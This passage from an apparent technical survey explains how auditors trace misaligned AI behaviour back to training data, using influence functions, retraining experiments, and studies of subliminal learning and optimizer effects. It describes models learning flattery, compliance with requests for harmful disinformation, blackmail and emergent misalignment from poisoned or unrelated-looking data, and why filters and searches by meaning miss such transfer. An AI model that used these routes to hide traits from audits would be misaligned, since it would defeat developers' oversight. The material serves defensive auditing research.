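Kim and colleagues compared raw gradients, so their result applies most directly to scores without a Hessian. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether curvature helps. They trained small models with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical construction or fact. They kept the test questions that only the model with the full data answered correctly, and checked how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the construction or fact. K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and plain gradient similarity did worst overall.

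The success rate still varied widely. In the largest model, up to 86% of the top sentences contained the right construction for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". A simple keyword search found the reflexives every time. Many of the top sentences without the right construction were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the best methods reached 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, two thirds of K-FAC's top sentences named only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France.

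Sindlinger and colleagues got these results by subtracting the influence on a wrong sentence from the influence on the right one, which cancels much of what the two have in common. Without this subtraction, the scores for reflexives were poor. An auditor can subtract influences in the same way for a misaligned and an aligned answer to one prompt, ideally in the same format and of similar length. Because the formula is linear in ∇φ, the difference is the influence on the log-probability margin that Nadaf used to measure misalignment.

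### Examples that matter only as a group

Even an accurate score for each example can miss the cause of a behavior if many examples teach the same thing. Suppose a model is trained on 100 near-identical replies, any one of which is enough to teach it to flatter its users. Removing a single reply changes nothing, so the individual effects sum to zero, but removing all 100 would eliminate the flattery. Quirke and colleagues state that the methods in their library assume the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of its members' effects, which is false in this case.

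*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, also warns that influence scores may not predict how large the effect of retraining will be. The study checked its scores by training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed. Checking examples one at a time also takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of 50 training examples that took 2,550 runs, because each removal needed 50 repetitions to average out random variation. An auditor with a limited budget will usually learn more by removing a whole group of suspect examples and retraining.

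## Confirming a suspected cause by retraining

An attribution score predicts how a model would have turned out without some of its training data, and retraining tests that prediction. The auditor returns to the checkpoint from before the suspected stage, removes the suspect examples, repeats the stage with the same settings and measures the disposition again. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* describes retraining without an example as the conceptual gold standard, because it directly applies the counterfactual definition of a cause. Training on less data can change a model regardless of which examples are removed, so a badly designed comparison can still mislead.

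### Designing the comparison

To separate the effect of the suspect examples from the effect of having less data, the auditor also retrains without a random set of the same size. If S is the suspect set and R the random one, the quantity of interest is

m(D without R) − m(D without S)

Suppose flattery falls from 30% to 18% of answers when the model is retrained without the suspect examples, and from 30% to 26% when it is retrained without the random ones. Then only 8 points of the 12-point drop are specific to the suspect examples.

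Each condition also needs several runs with different seeds, which set the random initial weights and the order of the data. If the measured rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). With σ = 3 percentage points, the standard error is 4.2 points for one run per condition and 1.2 points for twelve, so a real change of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance with one run but easy with twelve. Using the same seeds in both conditions can reduce the error further, because any variation the paired runs share cancels out.

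Retraining with several seeds shows what the training recipe does in general, rather than what happened in one particular model. An auditor investigating a deployed model should therefore include a run with that model's original seed and data order, if the developer kept them.

Removing a fifth of the data from a single pass also removes a fifth of the updates, so if the disposition weakens, the cause may only be shorter training. The auditor can repeat some of the remaining examples to keep the number of updates the same. The auditor should also test the model on prompts that were not used to choose the suspect examples, since a ranking can pick out examples that matter for those prompts and few others.

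If the test finds no effect, the auditor needs to know whether it could have found one, which researchers can check by planting a trait. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as overconfidence, cheerfulness and a habit of mentioning goblins, using 5% of the prompts in each of two training stages. They then tried to stop the model from learning each trait. Removing the tokens that expressed it worked less reliably for broad traits. If this kind of filtering has no effect, that is therefore weaker evidence against the suspected cause when the trait is a general tendency than when it is a narrow habit.

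### Tracing a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri applied this kind of test to a behaviour that nobody had planted in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with public checkpoints. When they asked the model to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, it refused both before and after DPO. When they added "(no more than 50 words)" to the request, it still refused every time before DPO, but complied 95% of the time afterwards. The change therefore happened during the DPO stage, which used 378,000 preference pairs.

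To find the pairs responsible, they collected 150 prompts that showed the same pattern. They ran both checkpoints' answers through the model from before DPO and averaged the 150 differences in activation, harmful answer minus refusal, to get a direction v. They then scored each preference pair by how closely its own difference points along v:

s = cos(v, a(x, y_accepted) − a(x, y_rejected))

The highest-scoring pairs, at 0.57 to 0.59, were mostly explicit or insulting requests with detailed instructions about content and tone, where the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. The lowest-scoring pairs, down to −0.63, trained the opposite behaviour. As *Where do LLM values come from* points out, any behaviour has a most influential example, so finding it does not explain why the opposing examples failed to prevent the behaviour. Retraining on changed data measures the net effect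 of the change.

Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways, reran DPO each time and tested the resulting models on 120 prompts from real users, separate from the 150 used to compute v. They also removed pairs at random as a control.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers | Effect on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | No noticeable loss |
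| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Small loss |
| Drop every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No significant loss |

Removing 8% of the pairs eliminated well over half of the behaviour, which is strong evidence that those pairs helped cause it. Removal and swapping also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, so a general rise in refusals may explain a small part of the drop.

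The larger figure for swapping does not mean that the same pairs contributed 78%. Swapping removes one lesson and adds its opposite:

m(D) − m(D with S swapped) = [m(D) − m(D without S)] + [m(D without S) − m(D with S swapped)]

The first bracket is 63% of the original rate and the second is 15%. Only the first measures the effect of removing the pairs. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that many of the pairs have their labels swapped. GPT-4o had chosen the accepted answers by grading several candidates against a rubric, so an auditor could trace the labels back to the grader and its instructions.

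The 84% figure is harder to interpret. Twenty language models wrote the answers in the dataset. If all appeared equally often, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, or 140,000, which is more than four times as many as the first intervention removed. A fair control would drop four models at random. Xiao and Aranguri also tried four ways of ranking the source models, and each gave a different set of four. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with all 150 differences separately and kept the highest similarity. An auditor could reasonably report that the behaviour depends on which models wrote the data, but not that these four alone cause it.

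Scoring the whole dataset with the probe took 12 hours on an H100 (a data-centre chip), or about $30. A gradient-based method took 128 hours, or $320, and a judge based on GPT-5-mini cost $500. These prices exclude building the probe. To find the 150 prompts for the probe, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 and sampled 100 answers to each, with and without the added instruction, from both checkpoints, for a total of 3.2 million answers. GPT-5-mini scored those too, which would cost about $2,000 at the judge's price per answer on the training data, or less if the answers were shorter. The gradient-based method also used the 150 prompts, but the judge-based method did not need them.

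The experiments removed sets of 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs. The probe also did worse than both the judge and the gradients at 3,000, and its advantage appeared only with larger sets. An auditor looking for a short list of responsible examples might do better with the judge or the gradients. Xiao and Aranguri do not report results across several seeds, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

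Removing or reweighting data does not always work this well. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a follow-up on about 260,000 preference pairs from a later OLMo dataset, found that training on the corrected data restored the model's refusals but only partly reduced its tendency to invent web links and to praise users who ask nonsensical questions about physics. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops OLMo, points out that such work requires the preference data, the intermediate checkpoints and the training recipe. For most commercial models, only the developer has all three.

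### Bad examples and influential examples

A successful removal shows that a set of examples matters as a whole, but some examples in it may matter much more than others. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the advice and retrained, choosing what to remove in different ways. One method ranked the examples by influence scores, and another used WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. For each method they trained 12 models, using four initialisations and three data orders.

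| Fifth of the advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | Barely changed |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Removing bad advice could therefore make the model worse. The least influential examples seem to have diluted the effect of the others, although they were still bad and a model trained only on them also became misaligned. One of these weaker examples recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. One of the most influential examples tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses, post randomly on social media and hope for the best. Confident and obviously wrong advice tended to be more influential, but these qualities explained only part of the difference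 in influence.

The results hardly changed when Paulo and colleagues repeated examples to keep the number of updates constant. They also held up when the influence scores used only half of the test questions, although the final test also included that half. In a better check, scores based on one type of question, such as everyday advice, still predicted misalignment on other types. Some of the effect may come from how well the model learned the narrow task. After training on only the least influential fifth of the examples, the model gave misaligned career advice slightly under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of them.

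The clearest contrast came from a dataset that was half good advice and half bad. WildGuard separated the halves almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the influence scores. Yet removing the fifth of the examples with the highest influence scores reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful.

Influence scores can remove more misalignment than a classifier, even if they mistake a few good examples for bad ones, when the bad examples they find have larger effects. As a simplified example, suppose each method removes 1,000 examples. The classifier removes 1,000 bad ones that each add one unit of misalignment on average, which reduces misalignment by 1,000 units. The influence scores remove 960 bad examples that add 1.2 units each and 40 good ones that add none, which reduces it by 1,152 units.

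The advantage can disappear when the auditor removes so much data that almost no bad examples remain. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed half the mixture.

| Method of choosing 6,000 examples to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
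| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The judge left only 163 risky examples, apparently too few to cause misalignment. In the experiment with mixed career advice, many bad examples remained whichever fifth Paulo and colleagues removed, so the result depended on which ones were left. The table also suggests that some risky examples had more influence than others, since the method based on activation shifts removed fewer of them than the influence function did, yet resulted in half as much misalignment. Influence functions did little better than random removal here, so an auditor can't assume that a method that ranked examples well in one dataset will do so in the next.

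### Why influence depends on the model

The examples that matter most to one model may matter less to another. Paulo and colleagues scored the same advice with models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. For car advice, the rank correlations between most models were 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice some were negative. Different seeds of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement. Retraining confirmed that the differences matter, since scores from Qwen or Llama models were generally less effective than OLMo's own for choosing which examples to remove from OLMo's training data.

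One reason is that an example teaches a model only what it doesn't already predict. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write the gradient of the usual training loss on a token as

∇L = (1 − p) ∇L_odds

where p is the probability that the model gives the token and L_odds is the negative logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). If one model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.99, the factors are 0.4 and 0.01. The same token then has a weight 40 times as large in the first model. The rest of the gradient also differs, because each model has its own weights.

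To save compute, an auditor might score the data with a small public model and remove the highest-scoring examples from a larger model's training set. This can produce a reasonable list of suspected examples, but if removing them has no effect, the small model may have picked the wrong ones. The final test has to use the model under investigation, or at least a copy of its starting checkpoint.

### When one cause hides another

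Whole datasets can be redundant, just as near-identical examples can, so retraining may seem to rule out data that could have caused the disposition. Suppose either of two datasets, A and B, is enough to teach a model to flatter its users. A model retrained without A will still learn to flatter from B, so removing A may show no effect.

| Training data | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| Neither dataset | 0% |
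| A only | 30% |
| B only | 30% |
| A and B | 30% |

An auditor who removes the datasets one at a time will clear both. The four conditions reveal the redundancy through their interaction:

m(A and B) − m(A) − m(B) + m(neither) = 30 − 30 − 30 + 0 = −30

A negative value means the causes overlap, and a positive value means they strengthen each other, as when the clean examples strengthened the effect of Clarke and colleagues' reward-hacking examples.

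The career advice is an example of overlap. A random 5% of it, about 300 examples, made OLMo roughly as misaligned as the full dataset did. If an auditor randomly divided the advice into fifths and retrained the model without each one in turn, the misalignment rate would barely change. The auditor could then wrongly conclude that no part of the dataset caused the misalignment, even though the full dataset raised the rate from under 5% to about 45%.

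Attribution scores that add up individual effects miss such overlap. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a term for each pair of examples, which improved predictions of what removing a group would do in small classifiers. Yu and colleagues tested how well scores find repeated evidence by teaching a model invented facts. With one document per fact, the TRAK method ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10% of the right documents appeared in its top 50. For EK-FAC, the share fell from 70% to 45%. Much of the problem came from averaging over the whole document, which hid the effect of a few important tokens. Using L_odds and keeping only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share by 35 to 72 percentage points, so attribution can sometimes work even when there are many similar causes.

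Ordinary post-training may contain too many overlapping causes for removing suspect examples to work. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several methods to rank the examples and removed the top 10% or 25%. Except for refusal, this rarely reduced a behaviour more than removing random examples did. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained anything like the phrase about valid feelings, yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use it less.

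Training on coding problems alone also produced the liberal lean and most of the other behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had many of them before fine-tuning and that almost any assistant data brings them out. Coding data did not increase refusal, but refusal returned when they added the documents most associated with it. Adding suspect data to a dataset that doesn't produce a behaviour shows whether the data are enough to produce it, which removing them from the original dataset can't show when other causes remain.

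Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) reports a case in which removing data and replacing it gave different results. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash often doubted that the year was 2026. The researchers fine-tuned its pretrained version on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. The model learned the doubt from answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not from OLMo's own training answers, which came from other models. In the Gemini version, dropping the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect, but keeping those prompts and replacing Gemini's answers with OLMo's removed the doubt.

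The equation for swapped labels applies here too. Since removal had an effect close to zero, nearly all of the change came from training on the replacement answers. Gemini's other answers were apparently enough to produce the confusion unless something contradicted them. The reverse experiment is better evidence that the date answers cause the confusion. Using Gemini's answers on only those 734 prompts, and OLMo's everywhere else, was enough to produce it. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail in an artificial scenario, with 540 roleplay prompts in place of the date prompts.

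Whole training stages can overlap in the same way. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) compared production Gemini models with versions that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two groups behaved very similarly on most safety tests, so the later stages, including reinforcement learning, were not necessary for those behaviours. Reinforcement learning alone might still be able to produce some of them. To find out, the researchers would have to apply it to a model that had skipped supervised fine-tuning.

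## When the responsible data do not resemble the disposition

Auditors often choose which examples to remove before retraining by looking for text that resembles the disposition. They will find nothing this way if the model acquired a preference from data unrelated to it, as when Minder and colleagues' model acquired a preference for cats from number sequences.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls, yet it began to name owls as its favourite animal.

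Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 10,000 answers from each teacher. Before training, the model named the wolf as its favourite animal in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it did so in 50.4%.

That was the best result across LoRA adapters of different ranks (the rank limits how complex a change the adapter can make). The rate was 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also reports no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. It is therefore unclear how often subliminal learning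 happens in ordinary post-training.

Whether the preference appears also depends on the test prompt. Nief and colleagues trained the wolf student under Qwen's default system prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen. With an empty system prompt, the same student named wolves only 12.9% of the time, so an auditor who tests under a prompt other than the training one could miss the preference.

### Why the student has to share the teacher's model

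Blank and colleagues explain the transfer with a direction. They computed a teacher vector by subtracting the teacher's average activations under a neutral prompt from its average activations under the instruction to love an animal. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed the teacher vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Resetting a trained student's activations along its own learned direction removed more than half of the preference.

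Adding a cat vector to a model's activations makes it talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in a way that depends on the model. Steering a model with its own vector made it better at predicting numbers it had written under the instruction, but steering OLMo with its own vector made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Training a student from another family on a model's numbers is therefore unlikely to teach it the vector.

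Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between animals and numbers is meaningful, as it would be if a cat-loving model wrote more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a meaningful link, but the change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This suggests that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the signal, but does not show that they carry all of it in the original models.

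Because the effect requires a shared model, records of who or what wrote the data are important to an auditor. Number sequences written by a different model family are an unlikely source of the preference, but sequences written by an earlier version of the audited model remain a possible source, however harmless they look.

### What a search by meaning misses

Hadley and Gultepe also looked for the animal in the original model's activations. They averaged the activations over 512 answers from a teacher steered towards an animal, and over 512 from the unmodified model. The difference between the two averages did not point towards the animal's vector, and steering with it had no coherent effect. The vector filter relies on activations, so it would probably miss these sequences. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to identify the preference from the numbers, and this also failed.

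Gradients retain a little more information about the teacher's preference. Hadley and Gultepe found that in Gemma, the average gradient on a steered teacher's numbers pointed partly towards the vector for the animal the teacher was steered to prefer. The pattern was weaker in Llama. They could recognise it only because they already had the animal vectors to compare it with. When the preference came from a system prompt, they found no sign of it in the gradients, although Blank and colleagues detected a small component along the teacher vector in that case.

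*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains why this signal is distorted. Let Δ be the trait vector added to the teacher's activations, and let the Fisher matrix F measure how strongly a change in each direction affects the predicted numbers. For a small Δ, the average first update points along FΔ instead of Δ. If Δ = (1, 3) and F multiplies the two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, the update points along (10, 0.3), about 70 degrees away from Δ.

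Further training gradually corrects the distortion. With learning rate η, the share of a component that the student has recovered after k steps is

1 − (1 − ηλ)^k

where λ is the factor by which F multiplies that component. With η = 0.05, ten steps recover 99.9% of the first coordinate but only 5% of the second, which needs about 1,000 steps to pass 99%. The correction also amplifies noise, because each training token is only one random draw from the teacher's probabilities. When Chen and colleagues trained on the full probabilities, a few hundred sequences were enough to recover Δ almost exactly. With sampled tokens, tens of thousands still left the student well short.

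The students learned only a single vector, which is simpler than ordinary fine-tuning. But if the same holds more widely, the numbers in one sequence are mostly noise and the preference is visible only across thousands of sequences, so an auditor is unlikely to find one responsible example.

### Attribution methods on subliminal data

In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradient-based scores could find the responsible numbers anyway, using three models with three target animals each. The first method scored each training example by the cosine between its gradient and the gradient on answers naming the animal. The second subtracted the average score for 16 other animals, and the third was EK-FAC.

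They compared these with divergence tokens, the positions where teacher models with different animal preferences would generate different numbers. Finding them requires several such teachers, which an auditor investigating an unknown preference would not have.

To test a ranking, the researchers trained one student on the top tenth of the data and another on the bottom tenth. They divided the difference in preference between the two students by the full effect of fine-tuning, so a score of 1 means the two students differed as much as the fully trained student and the original model. EK-FAC scored between 0.25 and 1.30 in every setting when it ranked individual tokens. Divergence tokens usually did better. The two cosine methods had no statistically significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

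Ranking whole sequences was much less reliable. It worked fairly well in Qwen2.5-3B, weakly in Llama-3.2-1B and hardly at all in OLMo 3 7B, except for dogs. A sequence's score is the average of its tokens' scores, which can again hide a few influential tokens. For some animals, the tokens with the lowest EK-FAC scores also transmitted the preference about as well as those with the highest, so an auditor who removed only the top of the ranking would have left those low-scoring tokens in the data.

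EK-FAC's advantage over plain cosines fits Chen and colleagues' account, since its inverse curvature should partly undo the distortion that F introduces. But an auditor has to name the preference before computing any of these scores, because they measure influence on answers such as "dog".

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, remove that requirement by comparing several datasets from one teacher. They fine-tune the original model separately on each dataset, which gives one weight update per dataset. The teacher's preference should appear in every update to about the same extent, while the skills each task needs should vary. If Δ̄ is the mean update and S is the covariance of the updates across datasets, the estimated trait direction is

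û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Suppose the first coordinate represents the trait and the second a skill, and four datasets give the updates (0.9, 2), (1.1, 2), (0.9, 10) and (1.1, 10). Their mean, (1, 6), points mostly towards the skill. The coordinates have variances of 0.01 and 16 and zero covariance, so dividing each coordinate of the mean by its variance gives (100, 0.375), which points almost entirely towards the trait.

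Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, including number sequences, code and news summaries. They calculated the direction from nine updates and removed it from the tenth, which could suppress the animal preference with little or no loss of task performance. When they subtracted the component at several times its size, the model began naming the animal even when asked about other subjects. It also named the animal when asked for its least favourite, so an auditor would learn which animal the trait concerns but not whether the model likes it.

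The method points to the teacher as the source but does not rank examples. Egan and colleagues tested it on one model, using small LoRA adapters and giving the teacher the same instruction in every task. The method also returns a direction whether or not there is a hidden trait, so the auditor has to check for one by steering.

### How later training changes an earlier effect

All these methods assume that the suspect data made a definite contribution. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) shows that the same data can strengthen or weaken a preference, depending on the training that follows.

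AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, updates the weights using a running average of recent gradients, called the first moment, and a running average of their squares, called the second moment. A typical rule for the first moment is m ← 0.9m + 0.1g, where g is the current gradient. If owl data add 1 to g in one step, they contribute 0.1 to m in that step, 0.09 in the next, 0.081 in the one after, and so on. Most of their direct contribution to the weights therefore comes after the step that used them.

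Xu confirmed this by copying parts of the training state from a run with owl data into a matched run without them. Copying only the first moment did not immediately change the weights or outputs, but the two runs drifted apart during the next updates, although neither was still training on owl data. Copying both the weights and the first moment reproduced nearly the whole effect. An auditor who restarts training from a weights-only checkpoint may therefore not reproduce the original run.

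Xu then separates what the data contributed from what later training made of it:

- d_t is the change in the gradient at step t from using owl data instead of neutral data, with the weights and optimiser state held fixed.
- λ_t is how much the final measurement would change if the gradient at step t changed slightly. Xu calculates it backwards from the end of training, through every later update.
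- The product λ_t · d_t is the contribution of step t, and adding the products over all steps gives the total effect.

For a large change, Xu moves gradually from neutral to owl data, with α running from −1 to 1, and integrates:

effect = ∫ Σ_t λ_t(α) · d_t(α) dα

Suppose d = (2, 1). The contribution is 0.7 if later training gives λ = (0.3, 0.1), −0.7 if it gives (−0.3, −0.1), and zero if it gives (0.1, −0.2).

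In the main experiment, Xu trained small models for a few updates on numbers from either an owl-loving or a neutral teacher. Both versions then received the same eight updates without owl data, along one of three routes. Xu measured the effect as the difference between the two versions in the log-probability of an owl answer relative to a reference answer.

| Later training | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 7 seeds | Llama-3.2-1B, 12 seeds |
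|---|---|---|
| Engineered route | −0.658 | −0.131 |
| Route at right angles to the engineered directions | +0.008 | −0.017 |
| Opposing engineered route | +0.658 | +0.090 |

On this scale, a value of 0.658 means that the owl answer is nearly twice as probable as in the reference. In Llama, the owl data left differences in the training state that were nearly equal in size on all three routes, so the size of the difference did not indicate its effect on behaviour.

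Xu built the engineered routes from the direction of the measurement and the gradient difference between owl and neutral data, so they show what is possible more than what is common. The better evidence about ordinary training comes from 42 continuations, with six random data schedules for each of seven seeds. The owl data had a positive effect in 29 and a negative effect in 13. The seeds differed as well as the schedules, so we cannot attribute every change of sign to later data. A prediction based on the full continuation got all 42 signs right, but one based on only the first four of the eight updates did worse than simple baselines. Eight updates is a very short run, and it is unknown whether such reversals would persist over thousands.

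### What a score at the final checkpoint can misstate

An ordinary influence function is calculated from the finished model, so it has no term for when the model saw an example or what it trained on afterwards. In Xu's experiment, the owl data's effect depended on this, so a score from the final checkpoint could have the wrong size or sign. Weckbecker and colleagues calculated all their gradient scores at the final checkpoint. Following the whole training run might have improved the scores, but they did not test this.

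An attribution method that follows the training run also has to model the optimiser used in that run. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent (SGD), even for models trained with AdamW. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing examples from single updates and repeating the rest of training. For GPT-2, at the highest of three learning rates, including AdamW's moments in the formula raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.37 to 0.73. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

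The mismatch may matter especially for subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues found that plain SGD reached a similarly low training loss without passing on the preference. They mention that other researchers transferred the preference with SGD after tuning, but they could not reproduce that result. If Blank and colleagues are right about their setting, a formula that assumes SGD describes a run in which the preference would not have appeared.

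Even with the correct optimiser, the error grew with the learning rate and the amount of training after the example. Early examples are therefore the hardest to score accurately, and they may be the ones an auditor most wants to know about. A claim about their contribution should state the data order and the training that came after them.

### Beliefs instilled through reactions

Meaningful data can also look unrelated to the behaviour they cause. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on about 343 reactions, written as if by someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Words naming the belief appeared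 in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

The researchers tested the models on other topics, such as what a person remembers or how they explain an event. Each question had six possible answers, one for each belief. The share of answers matching the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from 16.7%. Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same events did not produce this increase.

The change also affected answers to factual questions. In three models, the version trained to see itself as incapable chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the version trained to see itself as capable, on questions that both could answer correctly. That phrase appeared in only 4 of the 343 replies used to train the incapable belief. An auditor who searched the data for refusals to answer would find almost nothing, but might find the cause by asking what the speaker of these replies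 believed.

Wu and colleagues then calculated a direction for each belief in three of the models, using how training had changed activations on 12 questions about immediate reactions. Adding this direction to the original model's activations moved its answers to the other kinds of question towards the belief, by 30% to 60% as much as training had.

They also split each adapter's weight update into three parts. The shared part is the average over all six beliefs. The valence part comes from the difference between the average updates for the negative and positive beliefs, and the rest is specific to one belief. Suppose the updates to one weight are 5, 3 and 4 for the negative beliefs and 2, 0 and 1 for the positive ones. The overall average is 2.5, and the negative average, 4, is 1.5 above it. The update of 5 then splits into 2.5 shared, 1.5 for valence and 1 specific to its belief.

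The last three columns of the table show how often the model chose the trained belief when it chose any belief of the same valence. Chance is 33.3%.

| Model | Shift from training | Largest shift from steering | Full update | Own specific part removed | Another belief's part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3 points | 13.9 points | 51.1% | 44.8% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.4 points | 5.8 points | 50.5% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
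| Gemma-4-E4B | 17.8 points | 7.5 points | 49.8% | 46.5% | 49.6% |

Removing the specific part eliminated only 20% to 41% of the excess over chance, which means that much of the belief remained elsewhere in the update. The researchers estimated the parts from adapters trained with two other random seeds, so the parts are unlikely to be just quirks of one run.

The direction and the specific part identify a belief, but several kinds of data could have produced it. When Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences to Llama in different ways, the shift was 22.0 points for the model's own replies, 16.5 for another person's thoughts, and 11.2 for examples on a therapy worksheet. An auditor who found the incapable belief would have to consider worksheets and stories about other people as possible sources, as well as examples of how the assistant should speak.

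## What an audit can claim about origin

An auditor doesn't always need to know where a disposition came from. If a model gives users working instructions for making a nerve agent, its developer can filter those answers or withdraw the model before anyone knows which documents it learned the chemistry from. When an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users in April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version, a fix that would have worked whatever the cause.

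The origin matters more when the developer must choose a lasting repair. A patch, such as a filter or a change to the activations, protects one model but leaves the training data unchanged, so the next model trained on them may learn the same behaviour. Patches can also fail, as Nadaf's edits to the weights did. Retraining usually costs far more, and it helps only if the developer knows what to change. Removing suspect data worked well for Xiao and Aranguri. It rarely worked for Rosser and Lee, probably because many examples had the same effect. A patch may then be the better choice, even though the cause remains.

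Knowing the origin also helps an auditor predict behaviour in untested settings. For example, the training examples for Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4.1 model mentioned an educational purpose. An auditor who knew this would think to mention one in a test prompt, and would find the misbehaviour that ordinary tests missed.

Blame also depends on a behaviour's origin. Suppose an assistant recommends its developer's products too often. The developer may have paid for examples that taught it to, or the pretraining data may have contained thousands of the company's press releases. A regulator would probably treat these cases differently, although users receive the same recommendations. Several companies may also share responsibility when one pretrains the model, another sells labelled examples and a third fine-tunes the result. Identifying the training stage and the data narrows down which company's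 work produced the behaviour, but that company's liability is a legal question.

### Comparing models without a common ancestor

An auditor who compares models from different companies usually has no earlier checkpoint that both models share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports two such comparisons between open-weight models, one of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

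Since subtraction doesn't work for separately pretrained models, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of middle-layer activations, half from web text and half from chat. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first matched corresponding stretches of text.

To offset the usual bias towards shared features, their version, the dedicated-feature crosscoder, reserves part of the dictionary for each model before training starts:

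ĥ_Llama = Σ_(Llama only) f_j w_j + Σ_(shared) f_j w_j,Llama

ĥ_Qwen = Σ_(Qwen only) f_j w_j + Σ_(shared) f_j w_j,Qwen

A feature in Llama's section can't contribute to Qwen's reconstruction, so its decoder for Qwen is exactly zero. Shared features can't take its place in the dictionary. But whatever the crosscoder learns in that section counts as exclusive to Llama, even if Qwen represents the same thing. In a test on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, the new design found more of the 102 concepts that belonged to only one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives too.

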